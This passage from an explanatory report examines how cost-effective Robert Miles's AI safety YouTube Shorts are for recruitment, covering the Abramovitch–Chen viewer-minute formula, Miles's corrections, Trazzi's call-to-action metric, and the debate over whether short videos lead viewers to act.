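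Thomas-Walters suggested comparing applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed out. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the program. Most cohorts are too small for this, so she recommended pooling several programs. Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, including people who might have arrived eventually. By that standard, a Short does some good if it gets someone to apply a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

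Her comparison would measure a program's effect on the people it accepts, so it wouldn't show whether a video had led them to apply. An organizer could learn more about the video's effect by giving Miles a separate link, asking applicants whether they already knew about the program, and having him post the Short in a quiet week in the middle of the application period. A jump in applications over the next few days would then be fairly easy to attribute to him. A jump close to the deadline would be hard to distinguish from the usual last-minute rush.

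## Estimates of what the videos are worth, and the dispute over short formats

No estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Miles's recruitment Shorts has turned up. The closest, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), covers his whole channel and compares him with other creators, using the poll described above as one input. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, including videos on AI safety. He and Abramovitch wanted a unit that would let donors compare AI safety projects, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares global health charities.

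### How the estimate works

The estimate starts from the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, and adjusts it for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Dividing by the cost of the videos gives a figure per dollar. Audience quality compares the average viewer with a random person in the world, who scores 1. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute of an average Miles video, which scores 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who most wants people to change careers might give 1 to a video urging that, 0.5 to one calling for a pause in AI development, and −1 to one with the opposite of the preferred message.

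Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages, so the first version used public data and guesses. Abramovitch took the views and lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watched 33% of each video, which came to 31.6 million viewer-minutes. He knew of about $300,000 in grants over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund. From this he assumed that ten years of videos had cost $100,000 a year, or $1 million in all:

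31,600,000 viewer-minutes ÷ $1,000,000 = 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube buys about 8 viewer-minutes. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10.

Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a quality score of 12. He defended this partly by noting that output per person is about seven times higher in the United States than in the world as a whole, and he thought Miles's technically minded viewers were even more worth reaching than the average American. He had wanted to go higher, while one commenter thought 12 was already too high. Miles's fidelity score is 1 by definition, and his alignment score seems to have been 1 too, since Trazzi complained that his own YouTube channel's overall score of 0.2 was one-sixtieth of Miles's. Multiplying 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar by these scores gives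 about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, a figure that depends heavily on Abramovitch's judgment of audience quality.

A reader of Abramovitch and Chen's newsletter version objected to using Miles as the standard for fidelity, because he is among the best in the field, and suggested Anthropic's videos instead. Switching would multiply everyone's score by the same factor, so the ranking would stay the same.

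### Miles's corrections

Miles replied in the comments four days after publication that his channel's actual watch time was 773,130 hours, or 46.4 million minutes. If Abramovitch's view counts and video lengths were right, people had watched about 48% of each video on average. A guess of 33% is reasonable for some other channels. In a December 2025 review of its first two long videos, 80,000 Hours reported that viewers watched 29% of one and 35% of the other.

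Miles also pointed out that the estimate left out his videos for Computerphile, which account for most of the time people have spent watching him. He put these at another 97.3 million minutes, or 74.8 million without the earliest ones, made before he had funding. He also thought the $1 million figure was far too high. Using an AI research tool, he found only about $300,000 in total funding, less than he remembered.

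These corrections make a large difference, even before any adjustment for quality:

| Viewing included | Viewer-minutes | Per dollar, if the cost was $1 million | Per dollar, if the cost was $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 31.6 million | 32 | 105 |
| Miles's own watch-time data | 46.4 million | 46 | 155 |
| With later Computerphile videos | 121.2 million | 121 | 404 |
| With all his AI videos for Computerphile | 143.7 million | 144 | 479 |

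The highest figure is about 15 times the lowest and is probably too high, because it includes Computerphile's viewers but none of its costs. The $300,000 also leaves out Miles's unpaid time, which Chen said the $1 million was meant to cover, and probably his Patreon income. But another commenter noted that Miles had spent some of his grant money on field-building projects other than videos.

The estimate was soon used in fundraising and recruitment. Mox, where Abramovitch had carried out much of his poll, advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, citing a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. New creators may not do as well. One commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate pointed out that judging video as a whole would mean including the channels that started and failed.

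### A one-minute Short and an 18-minute explainer

Suppose Miles publishes a one-minute Short and an 18-minute explainer, and each gets 50,000 views. With 33% watched, the formula gives:

- Short: 50,000 × 1 × 0.33 = 16,500 viewer-minutes
- Explainer: 50,000 × 18 × 0.33 = 297,000 viewer-minutes

The explainer scores 18 times as much because it is 18 times as long. People may well watch a larger share of a short video, but even if all 50,000 watched the Short to the end, it would have only a sixth of the explainer's viewer-minutes.

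Abramovitch and Chen reported that short videos were not among the most cost-effective. Jeff Kaufman commented that this followed almost directly from the measure they had chosen. He would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, since a good video puts the most important things first. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would prefer the hour-long video if it reached 5 or 6 million. At 5 million, he would be valuing one viewer of the long video as much as at least 20 viewers of the short one. Counting minutes would make it 30, so he may value short videos slightly more than his formula implies.

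Michael Dickens suggested using the logarithm of the minutes each person watches, so that each extra minute adds less than the one before. Taking the logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, for example, reduces the explainer's advantage over the Short from 18 times to about seven times. Dickens also ranked ten channels by views per dollar, ignoring length. Trazzi's TikTok came first by a wide margin, with 217 views per dollar, while Miles's channel had seven.

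The Short would be worth as much per dollar as the explainer if it cost an eighteenth as much to make, so if the explainer took 18 working days, Miles would have to finish the Short in one, which seems feasible for a notice about a bootcamp. But the estimate for Miles averages over everything on his channel, so it doesn't measure what one more Short would add.

A more basic problem is that viewer-minutes don't measure how many people a recruitment video persuades to apply. At the channel's original average of 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar, the Short's 16,500 viewer-minutes are worth about $520, whether nobody applies to the bootcamp or ten people do. A viewer who leaves after 20 seconds to fill in the application form counts for less than one who watches to the end and doesn't apply.

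### Counting actions instead

Michaël Trazzi, in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), proposed replacing minutes with actions. Abramovitch had said that what he really wanted to buy was thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. If so, Trazzi argued, the formula should multiply views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks:

quality-adjusted views = views × audience quality × fidelity × alignment × successful calls to action per view

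Trazzi's main example was a May 2025 video by the YouTube channel Siliconversations. It urged people to email their political representatives about the risks of AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI that let them do so in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and a much larger channel, Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views but produced far fewer emails, as far as Trazzi could learn from people at both organizations. He thought Siliconversations did better because the whole video was about sending the email, while many creators discuss AI risk in general and leave a link underneath.

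That is encouraging for Miles's recruitment Shorts, which also had a single purpose. But the number of people who send an email that takes 17 seconds is a poor guide to how many will apply for a full-time bootcamp in Berkeley. Trazzi's formula counts both as one successful action, so anyone using it to compare videos would first have to decide how many emails an application is worth. The formula could also count an audience's suitability twice, since a suitable audience gets a higher quality score and is also more likely to apply.

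Trazzi himself thought that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted, because a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years. He recommended comparing similar kinds of video and looking for the stage where the field was losing the most potential recruits. He also suggested that 80,000 Hours check whether its traffic had risen after Miles's 2025 career video, which linked to its advice service.

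80,000 Hours has had trouble with the same question for its own videos. It knew how long people watched but said it lacked good data on who they were or whether they changed their behavior. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, a much larger uncertainty than any in the dispute over Miles's costs.

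### Can short videos get people to act?

Drew Spartz, who makes long videos for the channel AI Species, had considered making short ones but decided against it. In a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's estimate, he wrote that creators who work only in short formats are known for having little influence over their audiences, and that they struggle to get people to buy a product or join a Discord server, let alone a protest. He contrasted them with podcasters and makers of longer videos, citing as an example the many people in AI safety who credit Miles.

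As evidence, Spartz cited what advertisers pay. He estimated that a view of a short video earns between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a long one. Part of this gap is due to length. If people watch the same share of each, a view of an 18-minute video lasts 18 times as long as a view of a one-minute video. Per minute watched, the short video would then earn between nearly twice as much as the long one and less than a fifth as much. But for recruitment, the price per view is more relevant than the price per minute, because a person can apply only once however long they watch.

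Neel Nanda, one of the mentors in the MATS cohort that Miles advertised, doubted that people pay much attention in a scrolling feed. He expected most TikTok viewers to watch a video for a while as part of an endless stream and then move on. Even those who became interested might miss much of the video before leaving this frame of mind.

Another commenter, Matt Brooks, thought a TikTok might be the only thing about AI safety that some people see. Trazzi made short videos for a similar reason. He thought most outreach was aimed at people who watch long YouTube videos and missed those on TikTok. He told Nanda that most of his viewing time came from people who watched a whole video, and that a decent share of them then followed him. Trazzi had 2.4 million views in two weeks in August and September 2025, half on TikTok and half on YouTube. His most popular TikTok had 1.4 million views, and he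 reported that 15.5% of viewers, about 217,000 people, finished it. (His retention data suggested 10%, which would be 140,000.) About 11,000 people followed his account after seeing it, or one for every 127 views.

This is evidence that some people stop scrolling, but following an account takes one tap and commits them to nothing. It was also his most successful video. Six of his ten most popular videos ran for more than a minute, and four of those ran for more than two. He found that clips of 10 to 20 seconds got few views. Miles's Shorts in 2022 had to fit into about a minute.

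The dispute also raised the estimate for Trazzi's TikTok, which Abramovitch and Chen had originally put at 18 viewer-minutes per dollar. Trazzi supplied a corrected total of 4.15 million minutes, which gives 160 per dollar even at the higher of the two disputed cost figures, about five times the original estimate for Miles. The low ranking of short videos therefore depends heavily on the quality scores. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's TikTok 0.1, which lowers its figure to 16, while Trazzi gave it 1.0 after halving his own fidelity score in response to Nanda.

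Abramovitch gave the low score partly because Trazzi mostly posted clips of other people's interviews. Miles could write and present a Short for the purpose, so that objection applies less to him. Abramovitch's other reason, that short videos attract a much less suitable audience, would apply if the feed showed Miles's Shorts mainly to strangers.

These objections apply less to Miles's subscribers. Spartz was criticizing people who make only short videos, and Miles had spent years earning his audience's trust with long ones. Someone who already understands why alignment matters needs little more from a Short than the program's name, the deadline and a link. Nanda's objection still applies to some extent, since subscribers also scroll idly, but they are more likely to recognize Miles and stop to watch.

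Trazzi's case for short videos is weaker here too, because Miles had already reached these people. A Short could still tell them about a program they hadn't heard of, but so could a sentence at the end of his next long video, though he published irregularly and might not have released one before the deadline. The number of subscribers among the recruitment Shorts' viewers is unknown, but Miles may be able to find it in the figures YouTube gives creators.
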